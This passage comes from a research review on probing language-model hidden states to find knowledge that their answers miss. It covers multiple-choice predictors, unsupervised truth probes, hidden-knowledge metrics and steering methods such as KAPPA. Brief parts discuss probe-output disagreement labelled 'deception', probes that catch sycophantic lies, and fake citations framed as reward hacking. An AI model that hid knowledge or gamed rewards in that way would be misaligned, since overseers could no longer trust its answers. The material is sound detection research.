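| Fine-tuning with QLoRA | 48.5 | 90.7 | 75.0 | 89.8 | 69.3 | 95.5 |

InnerThoughts beat direct querying by 10.8 points on AQuA and 5.0 on HellaSwag. The other gains were 2.3 points or less, and the 0.2-point gain on MMLU was not statistically significant.

Letter preferences explain little of this. Contextual calibration lowered accuracy slightly on all six benchmarks. Logistic regression on the logits, the linear probe calibration described earlier, gained at most 1.4 points. The neural network on the logits could have learned more complex corrections but did no better overall.

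InnerThoughts beat the better of the two logit-based predictors by 10.2 points on AQuA, 3.7 on HellaSwag and 2.1 on LogiQA, and by 0.6 or less on the other three datasets. The LogiQA test set is small, so each score on it has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.4 points, and only the AQuA and HellaSwag differences are clear.

The cleanest comparison is on AQuA, where logistic regression scored 36.9% when trained on the five letter logits and 44.1% when trained on the last hidden state, from which the model computes those logits. The labels and the type of classifier were the same. The last hidden state therefore contains information that helps predict the correct option but is missing from the letter logits.

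On MMLU, the same regression on the last hidden state fell to 65.9%, eight points below direct querying. The state must contain the information needed to match direct querying, which is itself a linear classifier on that state. Weights that would score 73.9% therefore exist, but the regression learned worse ones.

Having too many weights can't fully explain the drop. The neural network on the last hidden state has about eight times as many weights as the regression and scored 73.7%, but its training stopped according to its results on the validation questions, which limits overfitting. The regression on the last ten states also avoided the drop. Chételat and colleagues first compressed those states with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the states vary most. This may have prevented overfitting, but it probably also discarded information useful for AQuA,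 where accuracy was only 38.5%.

Another possible cause is a mismatch between the training and test questions. MMLU has no official training set, as *Decoder-based Sense Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out, and Chételat and colleagues don't say where their 99,842 training questions came from. If these questions differ from MMLU's, weights that suit them may do badly on the test. A low score can therefore result from how researchers trained the probe or read the output.

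Adding the other layers helped too. On AQuA, the neural network scored 43.5% with the last hidden state, 45.5% with the last ten and 47.2% with all 80. The networks using one hidden state and all 80 are almost the same size, so the improvement doesn't come from extra weights. Chételat and colleagues suggest that later layers overwrite some of what earlier layers computed. Each of the model's 80 layers has 64 attention heads, and each head contributes 128 numbers. Keeping all of these separate would take 655,360 dimensions, but a hidden state has only 8,192. Some information must therefore be lost, though it may not concern the answer. Later layers may also keep the information in a form that is harder to read.

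The network's exact design matters less. A version with an attention step scored 45.8% on AQuA. Another version, trained on what each layer adds to the residual stream instead of on the running sum, scored 47.0% on AQuA and two points higher than the original on LogiQA.

### Other ways to read the output

Llama 3's vocabulary has far more tokens than a hidden state has entries, so the logits of all tokens together normally determine the normalised last hidden state. Whether the output lacks the information on AQuA therefore depends on how many logits one reads. *What do your logits know?* examines this with models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. Linear probes on the logits of "Yes" and "No" mainly recovered things that change the answer, such as noise in the image. Probes on more of the highest logits also recovered an object's size and material when the question mentioned neither.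 Chételat and colleagues tested only the logits of the answer letters, so part of the AQuA gain might also be available from other tokens' logits.

*InnerThoughts* also used a single prompt, and the choice of prompt can greatly affect accuracy. *FunDM* (Panchal, 2026) tested two prompts on Qwen3-8B, using 1,903 questions with up to ten options. Direct querying got 57.0% right when the prompt put the options on one line, and 74.4% when it put each option on its own line and asked for a letter in a separate instruction. That 17.4-point difference is larger than any gain from *InnerThoughts*.

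Cloze scoring would be an obvious further baseline for HellaSwag, since the task is to continue a text, but Chételat and colleagues turned the task into lettered questions. They note that the options often don't follow grammatically from the passage, which makes the questions hard even for people. Without a cloze score for Llama 3 70B on the same questions, it is unclear how much of the five-point gain comes from the baseline's poor method of reading the output.

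### What the training questions teach

The predictors on the logits control for the labels, but their input is only four or five numbers per question. They can learn that the model chooses A too often, but not that questions about trains tend to have a certain kind of answer. The hidden states contain much of the question's content, so a network trained on 68,226 algebra problems may learn something about algebra problems that the language model hadn't learned, as well as the habits of the people who wrote them.

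This is a serious possibility with AQuA because many of its questions are variants of one another. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) report that they collected 34,202 problems and that crowd workers wrote another 70,318 based on them, sometimes changing little more than the numbers. The researchers then set aside 500 problems for development and testing, searched the training set by hand for close copies of them, and removed about 3,070 questions, or about six for every problem set aside.

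Even this didn't catch everything. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) found that about 30% of the official test questions had near-duplicates in the training set.

Because there are so few official test questions, Chételat and colleagues split the original training set at random instead, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. That set still contained variants of the same problems, so many test questions probably closely resemble training questions. A network that reads hidden states could recognise the resemblance, whereas a predictor given only five letter logits has almost no way to do so. The random split may therefore explain part of the ten-point gap between them. Keeping all variants of a problem in the same part of the split would test this.

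They divided MedMCQA in the same way, and it also contains repeats. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that 64.5% of MedMCQA's training questions have the same correct answer text as at least one other training question. Always picking the option that was most often correct in training, without reading the question, gave 28.1% accuracy on the official labelled test questions, compared with 25.0% for guessing. Mantha also trained small networks on the hidden states of frozen models to match questions with answers. Measured improvements were 1.7 to 2 times as large on questions split off from the training set as on the official test questions.

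But InnerThoughts gained only 0.4 points on MedMCQA, which was split randomly and had the largest training set of the six datasets. So repetition among the questions is not enough to produce a large gain.

It is more informative to train on some benchmarks and test on others, because the predictor can't then profit from what is peculiar to one dataset. Panchal did this with small networks on hidden states from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. The training questions came from ARC, MedMCQA and a collection of science questions called SciQ, and the test used eight other benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Average accuracy for two network designs was:

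| What the network learned to predict | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option | 71.3 | 73.4 |
| The model's own letter probabilities | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| Direct querying, for comparison | 75.7 | 75.7 |

The networks trained on correct answers did worse than the model's own output, which they were meant to improve on. Stopping at layer 24 explains only a small part of this, since networks that imitated the model's probabilities from the same layer came within about one point of direct querying. The result doesn't carry over directly to InnerThoughts, which uses a model almost nine times as large and reads all of its layers. But it fits the InnerThoughts result on MMLU, the benchmark without its own training set, where the gain was close to zero. Hidden-state predictors seem to need training questions from the same dataset as the test questions, which suggests that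 they learn a good deal about the dataset.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

The last row of the accuracy table gives the accuracy of the language model itself after fine-tuning on the same labels. The fine-tuning method, QLoRA, stores the model's weights with fewer bits and trains small additional matrices inside its layers. Chételat and colleagues made these matrices as small as possible and went through the training questions three times. They treat the result as an upper bound, although more thorough fine-tuning might do better.

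On AQuA, InnerThoughts achieved 89% of QLoRA's gain. On CosmosQA, it gained only 1.9 points, compared with 12.4 for QLoRA. Training the model on the labels could evidently improve its CosmosQA answers a lot, but the predictor couldn't get the same benefit from the unchanged hidden states.

InnerThoughts trains much faster than QLoRA because the language model runs only once per training question and its weights need no updates. On four Nvidia V100 graphics processors, training took 35 hours for AQuA and 71 for MMLU, compared with 171 and 1,098 for QLoRA. Extracting the hidden states took about 98% of InnerThoughts' training time, so a regression on the letter logits takes almost as long. Averaged over the six benchmarks, InnerThoughts achieved 35% of QLoRA's gain in 16% of its training time. On the five benchmarks other than AQuA, the average was about 25% of the gain.

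Chételat and colleagues suggest that the two methods can also work together. *Growing Through Experience* (2025) applies the same kind of all-layer predictor to a fine-tuned Llama 2 model and reports better multiple-choice accuracy.

### Gains and the model's confidence

InnerThoughts helped most on the benchmarks where Llama 3 70B was least confident in its answers. Chételat and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between the two highest answer probabilities. If B has probability 0.64 and A has 0.24, the gap is 0.40. The researchers ranked the benchmarks by average gap, after stretching the scale near 0 and 1, and this ranking almost matched the ranking by gain. Only MMLU and MedMCQA, which both gained very little, were swapped.

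Low accuracy doesn't explain this order, because HellaSwag gained more than LogiQA even though direct querying was already more accurate on it (82.2% against 64.3%). Chételat and colleagues suggest that AQuA and HellaSwag need skills beyond language, namely algebra and visualisation, and that the predictor learns some of what the model lacks. If so, the gain would come from the training questions rather than from knowledge that the model had failed to express. With only six benchmarks, though, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. It also concerns whole benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the predictor corrects the particular questions on which the model was unsure.

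The predictor was also more confident than the model on the benchmarks where it gained most, but its probabilities were not consistently better. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the actual outcomes (lower is better), fell from 0.138 to 0.124 on AQuA, but regression on the logits achieved the same score. On LogiQA, the Brier score rose from 0.216 to 0.239 even though accuracy improved.

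In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested whether hidden states help detect errors when a predictor already has the answer scores, statistics from repeated answers, and the text of the question and options. They used logistic regression throughout. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding a hidden-state predictor to this baseline raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen2.5 7B and by 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gain for Llama shrank to 0.039 when the baseline also included the model's full response.

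The baseline used the question's text, so it could learn which topics tend to cause errors, which a predictor on letter logits can't do. But it represented the text only by how often words and character sequences occur. Some of the remaining gain may therefore come from hidden states being a better representation of the question, rather than from any information they contain about the answer.

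## Ranking candidate answers to factual questions

InnerThoughts gained almost nothing on MMLU and MedMCQA, which rely heavily on factual knowledge. Yet factual questions provide much of the evidence that language models contain more knowledge than their answers show. Most of these experiments omit answer letters and score each candidate answer separately, using either the output probabilities or a probe on the hidden states.

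### A truth direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a linear probe without giving it any correct answers. They completed each yes-or-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and read the last token's hidden state both times. To stop the probe from simply detecting the word "Yes", they subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and did the same for "No". The probe turns the two states into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true. Training lowers the average over all questions of

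loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, since only one version can be true. The second discourages the probe from giving both versions 0.5. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher test accuracy.

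Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the models' output was correct 62.8% of the time. Moving the threshold so that half the answers fell on each side, a form of bias calibration, raised accuracy to 67.2%. This closed about half the gap to a probe trained without labels, which reached 71.2%. A linear probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

The probe was more robust to misleading prompts, though the evidence comes mainly from one model, UnifiedQA. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's calibrated output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models.

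### When the probe and the output disagree

A probe that is right more often than the output may be drawing on knowledge that the output contradicts, or it may just be making better guesses. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, separated these cases by comparing how confident the probe and the output were on each question. They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

- In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intends anything.
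- In confabulation, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the probe and the output do well on different groups of questions.

They tested two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science questions with one correct and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true or false claims (CREAK). The probe was linear and read the last layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

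| Dataset and model | Output | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right when the probe was wrong nearly as often as the probe was right when the output was wrong, and the two rarely disagreed with high confidence. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. But the output's accuracy on CREAK was close to chance, and Liu and colleagues used a single prompt, which they thought other prompts could probably outperform.

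One study attributes much of the probe's advantage to better calibration. If the output gives 0.95 to a wrong answer and the probe gives 0.55 to the right one, the probe is marked correct, but 0.55 is little evidence that the hidden state contained the answer. The probe's probabilities matched its accuracy well on all three datasets, while GPT-J's output probabilities did so reasonably well only on SciQ.

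Unlike the output, the probe had also been trained on labelled questions. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on question-answer pairs, its output beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, although the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. In a talk about *Cognitive Dissonance*, Stephen Casper attributed the difference in calibration to this unequal training. But fine-tuning may have taught the model new facts or the habits of the question writers, so these results don't prove that the original output already had the information.

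### Counting correctly ranked pairs

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure hidden knowledge by ranking many candidate answers to the same question. For each question they take every pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate, and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct candidate scores higher) / (all such pairs)

For each question, K is the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers that are in the right order, with ties counted as failures. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. K is close to an AUROC computed separately for each question. An ordinary AUROC mixes the answers to all questions, so a probe can do well just by recognising hard questions, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out. That doesn't help with K, which compares answers only within a question.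 K also depends only on the ranking, so it can't be lowered by a shifted threshold, which *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) proposes as an explanation for gaps between probes and outputs.

Gekhman and colleagues use three output scores, which they call external. Two are cloze scores, one raw and one length-normalised. For the third, P(True), they ask the model whether the candidate is (A) correct or (B) incorrect and take A's share of the two letters' combined probability. This avoids the failure that Guo and colleagues found in lm-polygraph. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and the candidate.

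One of their questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B for two correct and three incorrect candidates, leaving out a fourth incorrect one:

| Candidate | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
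| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Correctly ranked pairs | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the three incorrect ones gives six pairs. P(True) scores "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" and "BMW engines" but the same as "BMW Group", and it scores "Volvo" above only "BMW engines". It therefore ranks three of the six pairs correctly, so K = 0.5. The probe ranks all six correctly, so K and K* are both 1. However, all its scores are below 0.5, so it would reject every candidate if used as a yes-or-no classifier.

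K doesn't measure how often the top-ranked candidate is correct. Suppose a question has two correct and three incorrect candidates, which form six correct-incorrect pairs. A score that ranks an incorrect candidate first and the two correct ones next orders four of the pairs correctly, but its top candidate is wrong. A score that ranks the correct candidates first and last orders only three pairs correctly, but its top candidate is right.

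### How much the probe adds

The main experiment used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model was tested on about 1,700 questions with hard-to-guess answers, such as who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician or who wrote a book. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the answer it gives when it always picks the most probable token, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which candidates were correct.

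They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they used the model's correct answer and an incorrect one sampled with more randomness. To keep the probe from learning facts that would help on the test, they removed overlaps between the people and things in the training and test questions. They checked this on Qwen3-32B with a test set that was half correct and half incorrect. Classifiers trained on the words or on the model's input vectors scored between 49% and 51%, while the probe scored 64%. This rules out overlap between training and test questions as the explanation for the probe's score. Overlap could still explain the AQuA result, because the training data there may have included near-copies of the test questions.

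The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every model and question type. Its advantage over the best external score was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma, an average of 40%. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 counts as 40%. In a smaller test with 200 sampled answers per question, the advantage for Qwen3-32B was 12.5%.

P(True) was the best external score in every case, and Llama's gap was small largely because P(True) worked well on it. The measured amount of hidden knowledge therefore depends on how well a model answers one verification question. Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but they report only three. None of the three was trained on labels, so a classifier trained on the external scores, like the regressions on letter logits in *InnerThoughts*,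 would have been a fairer comparison.

The probe improved accuracy only slightly. Picking the candidate with the highest probe score out of the 1,000 samples gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's usual answer and 22.3% for the sample with the highest probability. This comparison leaves out P(True). A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%, so the probe picked a correct answer on only just over half of the questions where at least one sample was correct.

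### Answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had added the correct answer to the candidates, and on 9% of the questions the probe scored it above every incorrect one, even though the model had never produced it. Some of these cases may be luck. With 20 different incorrect candidates, for example, random scores would put the correct answer first on one question in 21.

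"Volvo Buses" is one of the answers that never appeared, yet P(True) gave it 0.98, equal to the highest score in the table, so recognising this answer from the output didn't require a probe. The probe and P(True) both receive the candidate in their input, while a model answering freely has to produce it. The result therefore combines the gap between producing and recognising an answer with the gap between the output and the hidden states. Only the comparison with P(True) isolates the gap between the output and the hidden states. Lettered multiple-choice questions also require only recognition.

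Other experiments find unused knowledge without a probe. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models and drew up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, the models found correct answers to many more questions, although most needed no step-by-step deduction. Replacing the reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, still raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on one benchmark from 20.6% to 26.2%. The filler contains no facts, so the model's weights must have supplied the extra correct answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5 to 15% of facts they hadn't encoded.

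These results make it likely that models store facts that they leave out of their direct answers. But reasoning adds computation, so the hidden states behind the direct answer may not have contained those facts in a readable form.

### Which token to read

A probe's score also depends on which token's hidden state it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely. A reply might run "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", and a probe on its last token reads a state well after the answer. Orgad and colleagues read the exact answer tokens instead, in this case "Hartford". They measured how well each method separated right from wrong replies on several benchmarks, including TriviaQA (general knowledge), WinoBias (whom a pronoun refers to) and a set of mathematics problems. The table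 gives AUROC:

| Model and dataset | Best output score | Probe at end of question | Probe at last token | Probe at exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, WinoBias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
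| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Using only the exact answer tokens often improves the output scores too. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the lowest logit had an AUROC of 0.63 when taken over the whole reply and 0.75 when taken over the answer alone. The AUROC of the probe at the last token falls between the two.

A probe at the end of the question, before the model has written an answer, still reaches 0.72 to 0.82. It must be predicting whether the model will answer correctly, which may depend largely on how hard the question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by predicting one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. On the full test sets, the other model's states usually predicted correctness about as well as the model's own. On about 80% of factual questions, the models were both right or both wrong. Where one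 was right and the other wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. A model's hidden states therefore contain some information about its own factual recall, but most of what such a probe reads is also available from other models.

Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question, where recognising hard questions doesn't help. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tested, by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions. The large gains came where the model showed no preference for the correct answer, such as when at least half the samples gave the same wrong answer. Majority voting always fails in that case, so the baseline was very low.

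### More realistic wrong answers

Many probing experiments use false statements that are easy to spot. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), for example, made false statements by inserting random values, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". The probe, a small neural network, trains on all topics but one and then classifies statements about the remaining topic. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and measured an average accuracy of 82.8% at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, almost the same as in the original study.

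A follow-up test used false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. The same kind of probe scored 74.5% after training on the old statements and 76.9% after training on the new ones. Some of the false statements were more probable than their true counterparts, so the probe wasn't relying only on sentence probability.

The probes did much worse on the models' own answers. Servedio and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept only questions with roughly as many right as wrong answers. Average accuracy across the layers was 56 to 59% for Llama 2 7B and 56 to 58% for the older OPT-6.7B. Guessing gives about 50%. Tuning the threshold made no real difference.

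Several differences between the studies could explain why these figures differ so much from the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 that Orgad and colleagues report on TriviaQA. Orgad and colleagues' test mixes easy and hard questions, while Servedio and colleagues' selection leaves little difference in difficulty for a probe to exploit. Orgad and colleagues also used newer models and read the exact answer tokens, whereas Servedio and colleagues read the last token. No experiment separates the effects of these differences. Gekhman and colleagues' probe reached 64% on one right and one wrong answer per question, which is much closer to Servedio and colleagues' result. Hidden states seem to contain a real but modest signal for telling right from wrong answers to the same question.

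### From one dataset to another

Orgad and colleagues tested probes on all pairs of their ten datasets, since a probe trained on one should work on the others if hidden states mark true answers in one general way. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but they also counted reversed rankings as successes. After they subtracted the AUROC of their best logit score, the little transfer that remained was mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles. They conclude that models represent several kinds of truthfulness instead of one.

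Part of the failure may come from the choice of layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple statements classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10 it got almost every negated statement wrong, and only in the middle layers did it classify both kinds well.

Probes may also pick up features of the answers, such as their length, that correlate with correctness in only one dataset. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, append "True" or "False" to each answer and train a probe to predict whether the added word is correct. They balance the examples so that the answer's length or style alone doesn't reveal the label. Small neural-network probes trained on TriviaQA had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, a set of questions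 about obscure people and things. These probes beat ordinary correctness probes in five of six comparisons, but the two kinds of probe also differed in which tokens they read.

Probes benefit most clearly from training labels that cover more domains. For Llama 3.3 70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on other kinds of truth missed sycophantic lies, but one trained on all domains together did well on all of them. The choice of training labels can also matter a lot. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a probe trained on statements from TruthfulQA and SciQ had an AUROC of only 0.434 at separating real from invented citations, while one trained on labelled citations reached 0.886.

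## One probe for the correct answer and one for the model's choice

A probe's training labels determine what it reads from a hidden state, so Park and colleagues train two linear probes on the same hidden states. The knowledge probe learns to predict the correct option, and the prediction probe learns to predict the option the model will choose. If the knowledge probe's answers differ from the model's, they call the difference a knowledge-prediction gap.

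### How the probes measure the gap

Both probes read the residual stream at the same layer and token while the model answers a lettered question. From the hidden state h, each computes one score per option:

knowledge scores = W_know h + b_know

prediction scores = W_pred h + b_pred

Suppose B is correct but the model chooses A. The training label is then B for the knowledge probe and A for the prediction probe. When the model answers correctly, both probes get the same label, so only the model's mistakes can make them differ. The prediction probe often matches the model's choice on more than 90% of questions. Park and colleagues pick the layer where the knowledge probe does best on validation questions.

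They measure the gap in two ways. Agreement is the percentage of questions on which the knowledge probe and the model pick the same option. KL divergence compares their probabilities for all the options. With p(i) for the probe's probability of option i and q(i) for the model's, it is

KL = Σ p(i) log( p(i) / q(i) )

The KL divergence is zero if the probe and the model give identical probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. It can be large even when both choose the same letter. If the probe gives A 0.40 and the other three options 0.20 each, while the model gives A 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, they agree, but the KL divergence is 1.44. If the probe gives the four options 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and the model gives them 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10, they disagree, but the KL divergence is only 0.23.

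Neither measure takes the correct answer into account, so both need to be read alongside accuracy. The table covers Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both trained to follow instructions. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, here in a multiple-choice version, and PubMedQA of questions about medical research. Accuracy and agreement are in per cent:

| Model and benchmark | Output accuracy | Knowledge probe accuracy | Agreement | KL divergence |
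|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 80.1 | 61.8 | 1.01 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 47.8 | 50.3 | 60.3 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, MMLU Humanities | 59.9 | 62.5 | 78.5 | 0.78 |
| Qwen, MMLU Social Sciences | 78.9 | 79.0 | 95.9 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, MMLU STEM | 65.2 | 65.4 | 89.7 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, PubMedQA | 72.3 | 72.0 | 89.8 | 0.57 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 0.63 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 32.6 | 36.6 | 53.7 | 0.35 |

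The knowledge probe beat the output by about 20 points on TruthfulQA for both models. It also beat Llama's output by 29.3 points on BBQ-Age, which tests for age prejudice. But on MMLU STEM, MMLU Social Sciences and ARC-Challenge, the benchmarks that test school and university knowledge most directly, the difference was between −0.6 and +0.2 points.

On MMLU STEM, for example, Llama got 54.7% of the questions right, and the knowledge probe chose the same option as Llama on 91.1%. Although the probe was trained with only the correct answers as labels, it chose the same wrong option as Llama on at least four-fifths of the questions Llama got wrong. A linear classifier apparently couldn't find better answers than Llama's own at the layer the probe read.

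On GSM8K, the probe and Llama disagreed on 46.3% of the questions, but the probe's accuracy was only 4.0 points higher, so in many of these cases both must have been wrong or the probe must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, they disagreed on 37.9% of the questions, and in more than half of those cases the probe was right and the output wrong. Park and colleagues count both benchmarks among the three with the largest gaps, along with BBH-Algorithmic, a group of reasoning tasks such as putting objects in order from a list of clues.

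KL divergence gives another ranking. It is higher for Qwen on MMLU Social Sciences, where the probe and the model almost always agree, than for Llama on TruthfulQA. Much of the divergence probably comes from a difference in confidence between the model and the probe.

### The angle between the two probes

Park and colleagues explain the gap geometrically. For a four-option question, each probe has four rows of weights. Only the differences between these rows affect the choice, so the researchers subtract the average row from each. The resulting rows span at most three dimensions, out of about 4,000 in the hidden state. The probe for the correct answer gives a knowledge subspace, and the probe for the model's choice gives a prediction subspace. Each probe's scores serve as a hidden state's coordinates in the corresponding subspace.

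They compare the subspaces by computing principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one between directions perpendicular to those already picked. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ form orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂. An average of 0° means the subspaces are identical, and 90° means they are completely perpendicular.

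On TruthfulQA, GSM8K and BBH-Algorithmic, the average angle between the two subspaces was roughly 60° to 80° in the early and middle layers. It rose to almost 90° at the late layers that Park and colleagues chose for their experiments. Two random subspaces of the same size are about 88.7° apart, because nearly all pairs of directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular.

Perpendicular subspaces can carry related information. For example, if hidden states lie at the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) in a plane, their two coordinates are always equal, so each predicts the other perfectly even though the axes are perpendicular. In the real models, knowledge and prediction coordinates had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 on benchmarks with small gaps and 0.61 to 0.68 on those with large ones. Centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of coordinates arrange the same questions,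 was 0.4 to 0.8 at the chosen layers, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces.

The angle between the knowledge and prediction probes is harder to interpret, because a probe has thousands of weights and many different settings can produce nearly the same answers. For example, the prediction probe's subspace was about 65° to 70° from the one spanned by the answer letters' unembedding rows, although both identify the model's choice. Some of this separation arises because the probe reads an earlier layer than the output does. A useful comparison would be the angle between two knowledge probes trained on different halves of the questions. If that angle were also large, a large angle between the knowledge and prediction probes would be little evidence about how the model works.

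Across eight benchmarks, agreement tended to be lower where the angle was larger. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, where it was not statistically significant. Park and colleagues call the separation the "structural driver" of the gap, but we should expect this correlation whatever causes the gap, because the angle and agreement both measure how much the same two classifiers differ. The angle compares the two probes' weights, and agreement compares the knowledge probe's choices with the model's, which the prediction probe nearly reproduces.

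### Moving the hidden state

KAPPA, the method that Park and colleagues propose for closing the gap, changes the hidden state while the model is answering. It looks for a new state h′ as close as possible to h whose prediction scores equal the old state's knowledge scores:

minimise ‖h′ − h‖², subject to W_pred h′ + b_pred = W_know h + b_know

Let g be the list of differences between the knowledge and prediction scores of h:

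g = (W_know h + b_know) − (W_pred h + b_pred)

The move from h to h′ has to raise the prediction scores by exactly g. Any part of the move that is perpendicular to the rows of W_pred would make it longer without affecting these scores, so the shortest move is a weighted sum of the rows, W_predᵀ c. It has to satisfy W_pred W_predᵀ c = g. If the rows are linearly independent, this gives c = (W_pred W_predᵀ)⁻¹ g, and therefore

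h′ = h + W_predᵀ (W_pred W_predᵀ)⁻¹ g

Suppose, for a single option in two dimensions, that the prediction axis is (1,0), the knowledge axis is (0,1), the hidden state is (1,3), and both constants b are zero. The prediction score is 1 and the knowledge score is 3, so g is 2. KAPPA adds 2 × (1,0), giving the new state (3,3). The prediction score rises to 3, and the knowledge score stays at 3 because the axes are perpendicular.

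Later layers keep processing the state, so making the scores equal at one layer may not change the model's answer. Park and colleagues therefore include two settings. The multiplier α scales the knowledge scores, and β moves each score a fixed amount further from zero. With α = 30, the state in the example would move to (90,3). On TruthfulQA, applying KAPPA at one layer raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 67.8% with α = 30 and to 70.3% with α = 80.

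The next table compares applying KAPPA at one layer and at six. The TruthfulQA and BBH-Algorithmic figures are average accuracies over ten test sets with different randomly chosen wrong options:

| Model and benchmark | Unchanged model | KAPPA, one layer | KAPPA, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 56.4 | 67.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama, BBH-Algorithmic | 44.6 | 49.0 | 49.2 |
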